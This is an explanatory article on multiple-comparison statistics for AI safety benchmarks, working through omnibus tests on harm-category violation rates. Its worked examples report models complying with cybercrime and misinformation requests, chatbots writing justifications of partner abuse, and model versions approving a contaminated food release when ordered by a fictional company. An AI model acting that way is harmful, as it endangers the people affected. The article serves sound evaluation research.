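# Omnibus tests as gatekeepers for comparing AI model safety across many harm categories

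## Separate tests across many harm categories and the false findings they produce

An omnibus test is a single statistical test of whether any difference exists among many groups or categories. A significant result indicates that there is a difference but not where it is. Researchers in fields such as agronomy and the social sciences have used omnibus tests for decades as a first step before comparing groups one at a time.

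Evaluators of AI model safety face a similar problem. Safety reports usually give a separate figure for each harm category, meaning a class of harmful request or output such as cybercrime or self-harm. Anyone who compares two models category by category makes a dozen or several dozen comparisons, and some of the gaps that look real will be due to chance. A common proposal is to use an omnibus test as a gate and test individual categories only if the omnibus result is significant.

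### How a harm-category report comes about

The raw material is a set of prompts, each written to draw out one kind of bad behaviour. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a large and well-documented case. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe an official test with 1,000 prompts in each of its categories, which include violent crimes, privacy and hate. The model gives one response to each prompt. A panel of other language models then labels every response as violating or not violating a written policy, and the violation rate is a plain proportion:

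$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{violating responses}}{\text{all responses}} \times 100\%$$

The same calculation on one category's prompts gives that category's rate. The prompt determines the category, so if a response to a defamation prompt contains no defamation but helps with a crime, the violation still counts under defamation. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the benchmark's limitations.

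Other benchmarks score responses differently but produce the same kind of result. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) classifies each response as fulfilling or refusing the request. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which is based on government regulations and company policies, scores each response 0, 0.5 or 1 and reports the share of 1s as a refusal rate.

Analysts use the resulting grid of numbers to compare models within a category and categories within a model. Xie and colleagues compare models when they single out Gemini-1.5-flash as the only one that consistently refuses requests for legal advice. Zeng and colleagues compare categories when they find that models are less likely to refuse requests for advice in regulated industries.

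### What a single test can get wrong

In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained versions of a language model on different written sets of principles and tested them on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. On the 67 cybercrime requests, a version trained on principles drawn from virtue ethics complied 13.4% of the time, compared with 35.8% for a version trained on principles of subordination to humans.

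The null hypothesis for this comparison is that the two versions have the same underlying rate and that the gap is due to chance in sampling. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the null hypothesis were true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Del Pinal and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with the counts expected under equal rates, and got p = 0.003. This is below the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the result is significant.

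A Type I error, or false positive, is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true. If two models are equally safe in a category, a test at the 0.05 threshold will still give a significant result about one time in twenty. Most researchers accept that risk for a single comparison.

### How the errors add up

Problems arise when a report lends itself to many such tests. A family is a set of tests that an analyst wants to protect jointly against false positives. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family.

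The rate is easy to derive for independent tests. Suppose that the two models have the same true violation rate in every category, a situation known as the global null. Each test then has a 0.95 chance of correctly finding nothing. With $K$ independent tests, the chance that all of them find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself $K$ times, and the family-wise error rate is what remains:

$$\text{FWER} = 1 - (1 - 0.05)^K$$

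The chance that two equally safe models will seem to differ in at least one category is about 46% with 12 categories, 68% with 22, and 90% with 44.

These counts are realistic. MLCommons still lists 12 categories for AILuminate. SORRY-Bench has 44, which Xie and colleagues created by merging the taxonomies of ten earlier datasets and splitting the vaguer categories. AIR-Bench has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories from broadest to most specific. *HarmProfile* (2026) used 15 subcategories for its main experiments, then tested nine models on all 57 as a check.

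| Benchmark | Categories | Expected false positives under the global null | Chance of at least one, if tests are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 12 | 0.6 | 46% |
| SORRY-Bench | 44 | 2.2 | 90% |
| AIR-Bench, third level | 45 | 2.3 | 90% |
| HarmProfile, full set | 57 | 2.9 | 95% |
| AIR-Bench, finest level | 314 | 15.7 | over 99.9% |

The table assumes a single pair of models and one test per category, but Xie and colleagues evaluated over 50 models. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, which gives 53,900 possible comparisons across 44 categories. Nobody tests all of them formally, but a reader of a heat map can make any of them by eye.

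Coarser categories would reduce the number of tests but could hide differences within each category. Zeng and colleagues found that models mostly refuse hate speech requests overall, but the results vary by target. The models refuse hate speech about age, while many of them often comply when the target is genetic information, gender or occupation. A report with four broad categories would have hidden this variation, which is a good reason to use fine taxonomies despite the multiple-testing problem they bring.

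### When the formula overstates the risk

Independence is a reasonable approximation when an analyst compares two models on separate prompts for each category. It fails when several models answer the same prompts and the analyst compares every pair, because each pair shares a model with other pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) measures the effect by simulating four equally good models, which give six pairs. The formula predicts a family-wise error rate of 26.5%, but the actual rate over 2,000 simulated evaluations was 19.2%, almost four times the nominal 5%.

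If each of $K$ tests has a 5% false positive rate, the family-wise error rate can be anywhere from 5%, when all the tests produce false positives together, to $K$ times 5%, capped at 100%. The expected number of false positives is $K$ times 5% regardless of how the tests depend on each other. When the tests are correlated, false positives cluster, so more reports have none and a few have many.

Very small categories also lower the risk of false findings, at least with some tests. SORRY-Bench's base set has ten prompts per category. With Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for small counts, a model with no violations in ten prompts differs significantly from another only if the other has at least five. Chance seldom produces a gap that large when violations are rare, so the true Type I error rate is well under 5% per category and the 90% in the table is too high for that test.

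Del Pinal and colleagues compare three pairs of model versions on six HarmBench categories, which makes 18 tests, and state that they did not correct for multiple comparisons. Nine of the 18 have p below 0.05. If no version differed from any other, one would expect about one such result (18 × 0.05 = 0.9), so most of the nine are presumably real, but it is difficult to know which ones. The cybercrime gap is hard to attribute to the number of tests. The results for the miscellaneous category are much less secure. There, a version with no safety principles complied with 5 of 22 requests and each of the other two with none, which gives p = 0.048 in each comparison. Had it complied with 4, the p-value would have been about 0.11.

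### Most benchmark papers report no tests at all

Del Pinal and colleagues report p-values, which is unusual. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, writes that only 16% of over 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. The figure comes from *Measuring what Matters*, a review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). They started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, narrowed these by keyword and then with a language model to 522, and had 29 expert reviewers read those. The reviewers kept 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models.

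Bean and colleagues counted something slightly different from what Arawjo's summary describes. In 16.0% of the papers, the researchers used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". A paper with error bars and no test could qualify, so the share with a significance test may well be lower. There are also reasons not to read too much into the low figure. The papers date from 2024 or earlier, and when two people reviewed a sample of 46, their agreement across all the questions was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also covers benchmarks of every kind, and only 8.1% of them concern alignment.

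Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. In 79% of them, the main or only measure is a pass-or-fail proportion, such as a violation rate. These benchmarks typically report the proportion as a single number without a confidence interval. About 94% of all 210 acknowledge uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer.

The 16% does not show that the published differences are mostly noise, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, warns against reading it that way. A gap of 40 percentage points on 1,000 prompts is clear without a test. But leaving out the tests does not avoid the problem of multiple comparisons. Someone who scans 44 categories and reports the largest gap has still selected it from 44 comparisons, with no threshold to limit how often chance alone produces a reported gap.

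### The two-stage remedy and where it came from

In 1935, the statistician Ronald Fisher set out the classic omnibus gate for this problem, now called Fisher's least significant difference procedure. It uses the analysis of variance, which tests whether several groups have the same mean. For example, in a field trial with ten varieties of wheat, each grown on several plots, the analysis divides the variation between the varieties' mean yields by the variation among plots of the same variety. This ratio, the F statistic, should be near 1 if all ten varieties yield the same on average.

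If F is not significant, the analyst stops and reports no differences. If it is significant, the analyst compares every pair of varieties with an ordinary t-test at the ordinary 5% threshold. Two varieties count as different if their means lie further apart than

$$\text{LSD} = t \sqrt{\text{MSE}\left(\frac{1}{n_i} + \frac{1}{n_j}\right)}$$

where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of plots for the two varieties, MSE (the mean square error) is the variance among plots of the same variety, pooled over all ten, and $t$ is the cut-off from the t-distribution.

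Fisher's procedure is attractive because its second step leaves the threshold at 0.05 and relies on the F-test to limit false positives. A Bonferroni correction, the best-known alternative, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 45 pairs of varieties would have to reach p < 0.0011. Under the global null, the analyst using Fisher's procedure can report a false difference only after a significant F-test, which happens 5% of the time, so the family-wise error rate is at most 5% however many pairs there are. Statisticians call a guarantee that holds only under the global null "weak control". In the simulation of four equal models, an omnibus analysis of variance was significant in 5.2% of runs, close to the expected 5%.

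People would understandably carry the omnibus test over to safety reports, because a harm-category table looks like a field trial, with many groups, one outcome, and usually no prediction about where the differences will turn up. Many researchers also learned the analysis of variance as the normal first step with more than two groups. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) scored 20 commercial models on ten safety domains with 25 prompts each, and used analyses of variance to establish that scores differed across models and across domains. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), a study of how harmful prompts relate to harmful responses, reports both omnibus chi-squared tests and targeted tests of single categories such as violence.

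In the wheat trial, Fisher's follow-up tests compare pairs of the same groups that went into the F-test. But a safety analyst more often wants to compare two models separately within each of 12 or 44 categories, so the overall hypothesis is that all 12 or 44 differences are zero.

Researchers who use an omnibus test as a gate sometimes also correct the pairwise comparisons that follow. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026), a study of how four models respond to true and false headlines, compared pairs of models only where the omnibus chi-squared test was significant. It still applied a Bonferroni correction to the six pairs, with a threshold of 0.0083, and treated the results as exploratory.

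## Choosing the omnibus test that fits the question and running it

An omnibus test limits false positives only for the comparisons that its null hypothesis covers. A report on harm categories can contain three different kinds of comparison, and a significant result for one kind has no bearing on the other two. The examples in this section use real numbers from the two model versions in the cybercrime comparison above.

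### The example: two versions of one model on HarmBench

Del Pinal and colleagues built both versions on Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411, a language model from Mistral AI. They trained each version on 3,000 examples: 1,000 ordinary helpful answers, 1,000 answers to harmful requests, and 1,000 answers to prompts about topics such as power and human oversight. Both versions had the same harmful requests and oversight prompts, but the answers followed each version's own constitution, or set of principles. The constitution for the virtue-ethics version, VA, stresses excellence and autonomy. The constitution for the subordinate version, SA, leaves the model's goals to humans.

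Both models then answered the same 300 HarmBench requests, and another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged whether each response complied. Del Pinal and colleagues give percentages, which convert to these counts:

| Category | Prompts | VA violations | SA violations | Chi-squared, VA against SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical/biological | 56 | 2 (3.6%) | 2 (3.6%) | 0 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 9 (13.4%) | 24 (35.8%) | 9.05 |
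| Harassment/bullying | 25 | 1 (4.0%) | 0 (0%) | 1.02 |
| Harmful (misc.) | 22 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | undefined |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 1 (1.5%) | 7 (10.8%) | 4.80 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 29 (44.6%) | 29 (44.6%) | 0 |
| All | 300 | 42 (14.0%) | 62 (20.7%) | sum: 14.86 |

The chi-squared column was recalculated from the counts. The paper's own tests for these categories are uncorrected, and they treat the two models' responses as independent samples even though both models received the same prompts.

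### Three questions, each with its own null hypothesis

Someone looking at this table might want to know whether VA is weaker in some categories than in others, whether VA and SA differ anywhere, or whether the gap between them is larger in some categories than in others. Each question has its own global null:

| Question | Null hypothesis | Degrees of freedom for K categories | Result in the example |
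|---|---|---|---|
| Do categories differ within one model? | Equal categories: the model has the same violation rate in all K | K − 1 | VA 69.7, SA 58.2, each on 5 |
| Do two models differ in any category? | Equal models: the gap is zero in all K | K | 14.9 on 6 |
| Does the gap between the models vary by category? | Equal gaps: the gap is the same in all K, though it need not be zero | K − 1 | 10.3 on 5 |

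The degrees of freedom are the number of separate differences that the statistic combines. When the null hypothesis is true, a chi-squared statistic averages roughly its degrees of freedom, so a value of 14.9 is high for 6 degrees of freedom but unremarkable for 15. With $M$ models instead of two, the equal-models test has $(M-1)K$ degrees of freedom and the equal-gaps test has $(M-1)(K-1)$.

It is easy to run one of these tests and interpret the result as if it came from another. A gate for category-by-category comparisons of two models has to test the null hypothesis that the models are equal. A test of whether the categories are equal is useless for that purpose because it is almost always significant. Some requests are easier to refuse than others, so even two identical models would show large differences between categories.

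An overall comparison of models can also be wrongly used in place of a category-level test. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, asked six chatbots to write first-person justifications of digital abuse, such as tracking someone without consent. Each chatbot got 1,600 prompts, which varied the relationship to the victim, the kind of abuse, the history of consent and how strongly the victim resisted. Refusal rates ran from 0% to 96.6%, and a chi-squared test comparing the chatbots gave a statistic of 8,653 on 5 degrees of freedom. This is overwhelming evidence that the chatbots differ in how often they refuse, but it does not support the paper's main claim, that chatbots treat a wife differently from a stranger. The researchers rightly used other tests for that.

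### Testing whether categories differ within one model

The right test depends on how the benchmark scores responses. For graded scores, such as a harmfulness rating from 1 to 5, the F test from the analysis of variance is standard. The layout below follows the course text *One-Way ANOVA F-Test and Its Relationship to Two-Sample t-Tests*. Let $x_{ij}$ be the score of response $i$ in category $j$, $n_j$ the number of responses in that category, $\bar{x}_j$ their mean score, $\bar{x}$ the mean score of all $N$ responses, and $K$ the number of categories.

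1. Measure the variation between categories: $\text{SSA} = \sum_j n_j(\bar{x}_j - \bar{x})^2$.
2. Measure the variation within them: $\text{SSE} = \sum_j \sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j)^2$.
3. Divide each by its degrees of freedom and take the ratio:

$$F = \frac{\text{SSA}/(K-1)}{\text{SSE}/(N-K)}$$

4. Compare $F$ with the F-distribution on $K-1$ and $N-K$ degrees of freedom.

For pass-or-fail results, Pearson's chi-squared test does the same job. The analyst makes a table with one row per category and two columns, for violations and non-violations. Under the null hypothesis, the expected count in each cell is the row total times the column total, divided by $N$. With $O$ for an observed count and $E$ for an expected one, the statistic is

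$$\chi^2 = \sum_{\text{cells}} \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

At VA's overall violation rate of 14%, its 65 misinformation prompts would produce about 9 violations. They produced 29, and that category accounts for most of VA's test statistic of 69.7. The same calculation for SA gives 58.2. With 5 degrees of freedom, both p-values are far below 0.0001.

An analyst can also run an F test on pass-or-fail data by coding each violation as 1 and everything else as 0. For VA, this gives F = 17.8 on 5 and 294 degrees of freedom, which leads to the same conclusion as chi-squared. The two statistics are functions of one another, since $\chi^2$ equals $N$ times the share of the total variation that lies between categories. But chi-squared is the more natural choice for violation rates, because the F test assumes that scores vary about equally within every category. That assumption fails badly when some rates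 are close to zero, as in the miscellaneous category, where VA's 22 responses do not vary at all.

The result is also less interesting than its size suggests. Del Pinal and colleagues tested a third version, trained only to be helpful, which complied with 72.3% of the misinformation requests and 4.0% of the harassment requests. The categories fall in a similar order for VA and SA, at lower compliance rates, so much of the variation between categories probably comes from the prompts and how the judge scores them, and only some from either constitution.

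### Testing whether two models differ in any category

To test the equal-models null, the analyst compares the two models separately in each category and adds up the results. Suppose that each model answers the same number of prompts in category $j$, $n_j$, and that the models have $x_j$ and $y_j$ violations, or $z_j$ in total. Pearson's formula for the category's two-by-two table then simplifies to

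$$\chi^2_j = \frac{2n_j\,(x_j - y_j)^2}{z_j\,(2n_j - z_j)}$$

For cybercrime, $\chi^2_j$ is 2 × 67 × 15² / (33 × 101) = 9.05. The omnibus statistic is the sum of the $\chi^2_j$ over all $K$ categories. Each category contributes one degree of freedom, so its reference distribution is chi-squared with $K$ degrees of freedom.

The sum for VA and SA is 14.86. On 6 degrees of freedom, this gives p = 0.021, which is significant at the 5% level, so the individual categories can be tested. Cybercrime accounts for 61% of the total, illegal activities for 32%, and the other four categories together for about 7%.

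Neither model had a violation in the miscellaneous category, so the formula gives zero divided by zero there. Such a category cannot provide evidence of a difference in either direction, and it is better to leave it out of both the sum and the degrees of freedom. The p-value is then 0.011 on 5 degrees of freedom. Leaving the category out doesn't change the conclusion here, but it could in a report with many empty categories, because each one counted in the degrees of freedom raises the test statistic needed for significance.

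The result applies to these two models, not to the constitutions in general. When Del Pinal and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-35B as the base, the virtuous version complied with 19.7% of the cybercrime requests and the subordinate version with 17.2%, so the gap that dominates the omnibus statistic for Mistral-Large had nearly disappeared.

### How pooled tests cancel opposite differences

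A simpler approach is to ignore the categories and compare the totals. VA had 42 violations in 300 responses and SA had 62, which gives a chi-squared of 4.65 on 1 degree of freedom (p = 0.031). Del Pinal and colleagues report this as their overall test.

The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test is a refinement that compares the models within each category before combining the results. It is common in medicine, where the strata are hospitals or age groups instead of harm categories. When both models answer the same number of prompts, the calculation goes as follows:

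1. In each category, find how far the first model's violations are from an even split: $x_j - z_j/2$.
2. Find the variance of that figure under the null hypothesis: $V_j = \dfrac{z_j(2n_j - z_j)}{4(2n_j - 1)}$.
3. Add up the deviations, square the sum, and divide by the total variance:

$$\chi^2_{\text{CMH}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j (x_j - z_j/2)\right)^2}{\sum_j V_j}$$

4. Compare the result with a chi-squared distribution on 1 degree of freedom.

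VA's deviations are −7.5 for cybercrime, −3 for illegal activities, +0.5 for harassment and zero elsewhere. They sum to −10 and their variances sum to 17.47, so the statistic is 100 / 17.47 = 5.72 (p = 0.017). This is slightly stronger evidence than the pooled result because the large differences between categories no longer count as noise.

The order of operations in the third step is important. The summed chi-squared test squares each category's difference and then adds the squares, so a difference in either direction increases the total. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test adds the differences first and then squares the sum, so differences in opposite directions offset each other. *Combination of results from several 2 x 2 contingency tables* (Radhakrishna, 1965) describes Cochran's original method as a weighted average of the differences in the separate tables. This average can easily be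 close to zero when some differences are positive and others are negative.

Suppose two models are each tested on 100 cybercrime prompts and 100 self-harm prompts. Model A has 5 violations in cybercrime and 25 in self-harm, while model B has 25 and 5. Both have 30 in total, so the pooled and Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel statistics are both exactly 0. The summed test gives 31.4 on 2 degrees of freedom, with a p-value below one in a million. Anyone who used a pooled test as the gate would stop and report that the models do not differ.

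SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, the manual for a widely used statistics program, cautions that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no association or that no pattern is strong or consistent enough to dominate the others.

Another experiment by Del Pinal and colleagues partly shows this problem. They placed their models in ten fictional companies, each of which ordered the model to sign off on something that the company's own expert considered unlawful or unsafe. SA approved the release of a contaminated food lot in 89.2% of runs, against 60.0% for the helpful-only version, but it approved a rollout of unlawful data terms in 38.3%, against 55.0%. Six of the ten scenarios have p-values below 0.05, four in one direction and two in the other. The overall comparison, a paired t-test on the ten rates, has p = 0.301. This test is a valid way to check whether SA is worse on average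 across such scenarios, but its result would be a poor basis for concluding that the two versions behave alike.

A test that adds the category differences before squaring has an advantage when they all point the same way, because it concentrates the evidence into 1 degree of freedom. It suits a claim that one model is safer overall, after adjusting for category. A regression in any category matters for the gate, so the summed test, which squares each difference before adding, is a better match there.

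The smallest p-value among the categories can also serve as an omnibus test. Martín Andrés, Herranz Tejedor and Álvarez Hernández (2015), in *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons*, were bothered that the usual stratified tests can be significant when no single stratum is, and the other way round. Their solution puts the smallest individual p-value, $P_0$, in place of 0.05 in the formula for the family-wise error rate:

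$$P = 1 - (1 - P_0)^K$$

The omnibus result is then significant exactly when at least one category passes the corresponding stricter threshold. The cybercrime p-value of 0.0026 gives an omnibus P of 0.016 for six categories. Martín Andrés and colleagues point out that this method has less power because it also has to control the errors of the individual tests.

### Testing whether the gap varies by category

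A significant equal-models test leaves two possibilities open. SA might be somewhat worse than VA across the board, or it might be much worse in a few places and no different elsewhere. Statisticians call the second pattern an interaction between model and category, and the usual way to test for it is with logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j + \beta s + \gamma_j s$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a violation, and $s$ is 0 for VA and 1 for SA. The term $\alpha_j$ is VA's level in category $j$, $\beta$ is a gap common to all categories, and $\gamma_j$ is how much category $j$ departs from that gap. One $\gamma_j$ must be set to zero as a reference, which leaves $K-1$.

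1. Fit the model without the $\gamma_j$, which forces the same odds ratio on every category.
2. Fit it again with the $\gamma_j$ included.
3. For each fit, take the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed data.
4. Double the difference between the two log-likelihoods and compare it with a chi-squared distribution on $K-1$ degrees of freedom.

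In the example, the single odds ratio that best fits all the categories is about 1.8, meaning that the odds of a violation are about 1.8 times as high for SA as for VA. If that ratio held in every category, we would expect roughly 13 cybercrime violations for VA and 20 for SA, but the actual counts were 9 and 24. For misinformation, we would expect roughly 24 and 34, but both models had 29. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which combines these mismatches with those in the other categories, is 10.27.

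This time, whether the result is significant at the 0.05 level depends on whether the empty miscellaneous category is counted. With 5 degrees of freedom p = 0.068, and with 4 it is 0.036. The correct number is 4, because the category contributes nothing to either likelihood, but software that counts parameters mechanically may well use 5. The evidence that the gap varies is borderline, so conclusions shouldn't depend much on which side of 0.05 the p-value falls.

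The likelihood-ratio approach also shows how the tests are related. Under the equal-models null, the common gap is zero and no category departs from it. The likelihood-ratio statistic for this null is 16.07 on 5 degrees of freedom, which splits exactly into 5.80 for the common gap (1 degree of freedom) and 10.27 for the departures (4). The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test essentially tests only the common gap, so it can miss evidence of departures.

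Whether the gap between two models is the same across categories depends on the scale. If one model's rates are 2% and 30% in two categories and another's are 4% and about 47%, the odds ratio between the models is the same in both categories, and logistic regression finds no interaction. In percentage points, however, the gaps are 2 and 17. A report that discusses differences in percentage points can therefore seem to contradict its own interaction test even when both are correct.

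Lyu and colleagues applied an interaction test to features of the prompt instead of models and categories. For ChatGPT 5.2, they tested whether the effect of the victim's resistance depended on the relationship. With five relationship types and four levels of resistance, the test had (5 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 12 degrees of freedom, and the test statistic was 24.66 (p = 0.017). The victim's refusals reduced ChatGPT's compliance less when the relationship was intimate. The same test was not significant for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the interaction between relationship and type of abuse was not significant for either chatbot.

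Lyu and colleagues offer thin evidence for their claim that the two chatbots have different interaction structures. Claude complied with only 54 of its 1,600 prompts, an average of fewer than three for each combination of relationship and resistance, so the test could easily have missed a real interaction. Finding a significant interaction for one chatbot but not the other also does not establish that the two differ. Establishing that would require another interaction test with the chatbot as a factor.

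The Breslow-Day test also tests for equal gaps, by comparing each category's counts with those expected under a common odds ratio. Zelen's test is its exact counterpart. Software often reports a Wald test as well, which divides the estimated coefficients by their standard errors. In the simulations in *Testing the homogeneity of odds ratio across strata*, likelihood-ratio and score tests generally had more power than the Wald test, although the difference shrank in larger samples. The Wald test is a particularly bad choice when one of the models has no violations in a category, because the estimated odds ratio is then zero or infinite.

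### Low violation rates

The chi-squared distribution is a smooth approximation to results that can only come in whole numbers. The approximation works well when the expected counts are large. A common rule of thumb is that at least 80% of the cells should have an expected count of 5 or more.

Violations of safety policies are often too rare to give an expected count of 5 per model. A category with a 2% violation rate needs 250 prompts per model to reach that count, and one with a 0.5% rate needs 1,000, which is how many AILuminate has per category. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts per category, so the violation rate would have to reach 50%. In the HarmBench example, the expected violations per model are 2 for chemical and biological weapons, 0.5 for harassment and 4 for illegal activities. Only cybercrime and misinformation are well above 5.

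According to SAS, the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test requires only a large sample overall, while summing the Pearson statistics requires a large sample in every category. The Breslow-Day test also requires a large sample in every category. Under a common odds ratio, only 15 of the 20 expected counts (75%) in the five non-empty HarmBench categories exceed 5, just short of the 80% that SAS recommends. This is another reason to treat the interaction result as rough.

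Exact tests avoid the approximation by counting possible outcomes. In the illegal activities category, VA had 1 violation and SA had 7. Fisher's exact test holds the total of 8 fixed and calculates how often a random division of those violations between the models would be at least as uneven, which is 6.2% of the time. Pearson's chi-squared gives p = 0.029 for the same data, so the choice of test determines whether the difference is significant at the 0.05 level. Del Pinal and colleagues used Fisher's test wherever an expected count was below 5, so they report 0.062.

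Fisher's test is too cautious here, though, as it is for SORRY-Bench's ten-prompt categories. With 8 violations to divide, only a split of 0 and 8 would be significant, so the actual false positive rate is 0.6% and the test misses real differences. Martín Andrés and colleagues recommend unconditional exact tests, which do not treat the total number of violations as fixed. In one stratum of their medical example, switching to an unconditional test lowered the one-sided p-value from 0.147 to 0.057. These tests take much more computing, but that matters less now than it once did.

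The same example, with 63 patients in three strata, shows how far off a stratified approximation can be in a small sample. The exact one-sided p-value is 0.156, while the standard Mantel-Haenszel formula gives 0.076. A continuity correction, which subtracts 0.5 from the summed deviation before dividing, raises the approximate p-value to 0.157.

For the equal-models omnibus test, the most practical solution is a permutation test:

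1. Calculate the summed chi-squared statistic for the real data.
2. Within each category, shuffle the model labels among the responses at random, and calculate the statistic again. Count an empty category as zero.
3. Repeat the second step many times, say $B$ = 10,000.
4. If $b$ of the shuffled statistics are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$.

A permutation test doesn't require minimum expected counts or a choice of degrees of freedom. Shuffling within categories matters because shuffling across them would mix differences between categories into the comparison of models.

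For VA and SA, we can add up the probabilities of every possible division of the violations instead of shuffling them at random. This gives an exact p-value of about 0.005, compared with 0.021 and 0.011 from the chi-squared distribution. The exact p-value is smaller because some categories have almost no room to vary. Harassment, for example, has a single violation, which contributes 1.02 whichever model it belongs to, but the chi-squared distribution still allows for random variation there. In other data the approximation can err the other way, as it did in the 63-patient example, so sparse counts do not always make the test conservative.

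Most of these methods exclude categories with no violations. *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* describes the equivalent problem in medicine, where the Mantel-Haenszel method excludes hospitals in which every patient had the same outcome. A trial with many small hospitals can lose much of its data this way. Similarly, if a benchmark has dozens of small categories and both models rarely produce violations, the omnibus test may effectively compare them on only a handful of categories, so it is useful to report how many.

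### When both models answer the same prompts

The calculations so far treat the two models' responses as independent samples, but in most benchmarks every model answers the same prompts. Some prompts are effective against nearly any model and others against hardly any, so the responses are not independent.

McNemar's test uses this structure. It starts from the prompts on which the models had different outcomes, which statisticians call discordant pairs. If $b$ is the number of prompts on which only the first model had a violation, and $c$ the number on which only the second did, then under the null hypothesis each discordant prompt is equally likely to go either way. The statistic, on 1 degree of freedom, is

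$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Prompts on which both models complied or both refused do not enter the formula. When $b + c$ is small, an exact version of the test uses the binomial distribution, as for a series of coin flips. Arawjo simulated small AI evaluations with 15 to 100 items and recommends a variant called the mid-p test for paired pass-or-fail results. The HarmBench categories, with 22 to 67 prompts each, fall within that range. The mid-p test counts only half the probability of the observed outcome, which partly corrects the exact test's tendency to produce p-values that are too large.

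Lyu and colleagues applied McNemar's test to one chatbot at a time, using 300 pairs of prompts that were identical except for the victim, who was an intimate partner in one version and a stranger or slight acquaintance in the other. ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often with the intimate-partner version and Claude 10.8 times as often, and both differences were significant. Four other chatbots complied with almost everything, which left too few pairs to test in which they complied with only one version. The researchers deliberately oversampled the kinds of prompt that had already produced some compliance. This does not bias McNemar's test, which ignores pairs with equal outcomes, but the ratios may not hold for a more typical set of requests.

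The published totals for VA and SA don't show which prompts each model failed on, but they do limit the possible paired results. SA had 15 more cybercrime violations than VA, so $c - b$ is 15 however much the failures overlap. If the models never failed on the same prompt, $b$ is 9 and $c$ is 24, and the exact p-value is 0.014. If SA also failed on all 9 prompts that VA failed on, $b$ is 0 and $c$ is 15, and the p-value is 0.00006. The unpaired p-value of 0.003 lies between these. The more the models' failures overlap, the more the unpaired test understates the evidence.

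Del Pinal and colleagues paired results by prompt in another experiment in their paper, on how models react to plans to replace or restrict them. They did not do this in their HarmBench tests, and readers cannot correct it without the individual responses.

The omnibus version is again a sum, this time of the McNemar statistics across categories, with one degree of freedom for each category that has at least one discordant pair. Under the same limits on the overlap, the sum for VA and SA ranges from 12.3 on 5 degrees of freedom (p = 0.031) in the least favourable case to 22 on 3 (p below 0.0001) in the most favourable. These are approximations with small counts, but the omnibus test is significant at the 5% level however the failures overlap. An analyst who has the individual responses can use a permutation test here too, swapping the two models' labels within each prompt by coin flip instead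 of shuffling them across the category.

The test of equal gaps also has a simple paired form. For each category, the analyst counts the discordant prompts that each model failed, then runs an ordinary chi-squared test on the table of counts to see whether the split between the models varies by category.

With three or more models, Cochran's Q takes the place of McNemar's test. Let $k$ be the number of models, $C_m$ the number of violations by model $m$, $R_i$ the number of models that had a violation on prompt $i$, and $T$ the total number of violations:

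$$Q = \frac{(k-1)\left(k\sum_m C_m^2 - T^2\right)}{kT - \sum_i R_i^2}$$

The reference distribution is chi-squared with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. With two models, Q reduces to McNemar's statistic, and prompts on which all the models had the same outcome again have no effect. Q could be used to compare VA, SA and the helpful-only version on the 67 cybercrime prompts. Adding the Q statistics across categories would then give an omnibus test with $(k-1)K$ degrees of freedom, if every category has some discordant prompts. For graded scores, the paired counterparts are the repeated-measures analysis of variance and the rank-based Friedman test. Arawjo provides versions of both that allow for errors by an AI judge.

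Pairing matters only when comparing models. A test of whether one model performs equally across categories has nothing to pair, because each category has different prompts. If a benchmark samples several responses to each prompt, the analyst has to reduce them to one result per prompt or model the repetition explicitly, because none of the formulas above accounts for repeated responses.

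## What a significant omnibus result protects against

In the HarmBench comparison, the summed chi-squared test of the virtue-ethics version (VA) against the subordinate version (SA) gave p = 0.021. An analyst who uses that test as a gate would then test the categories individually and find two with p-values below 0.05 on Pearson's test: cybercrime (0.003) and illegal activities (0.029). At the usual 5% risk of error, the omnibus result supports only the claim that VA and SA differ in at least one category. It gives much less support to the claim that they differ on illegal activities, because differences in other categories could have produced the significant omnibus result.

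### Weak and strong control

Weak control limits the family-wise error rate only under the global null, when no category differs. Strong control keeps the rate at or below 5% no matter which categories truly differ. Shaffer (1995), in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, a review for psychologists, lists Fisher's procedure among those with only weak control. She adds that weak control "without other safeguards is unsatisfactory" and that much of the literature had ignored the distinction.

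A gate gives weak control because, under the global null, a false positive in a category can occur only if the omnibus test has already produced one:

$$P(\text{at least one false finding}) \le P(\text{omnibus test significant}) = 0.05$$

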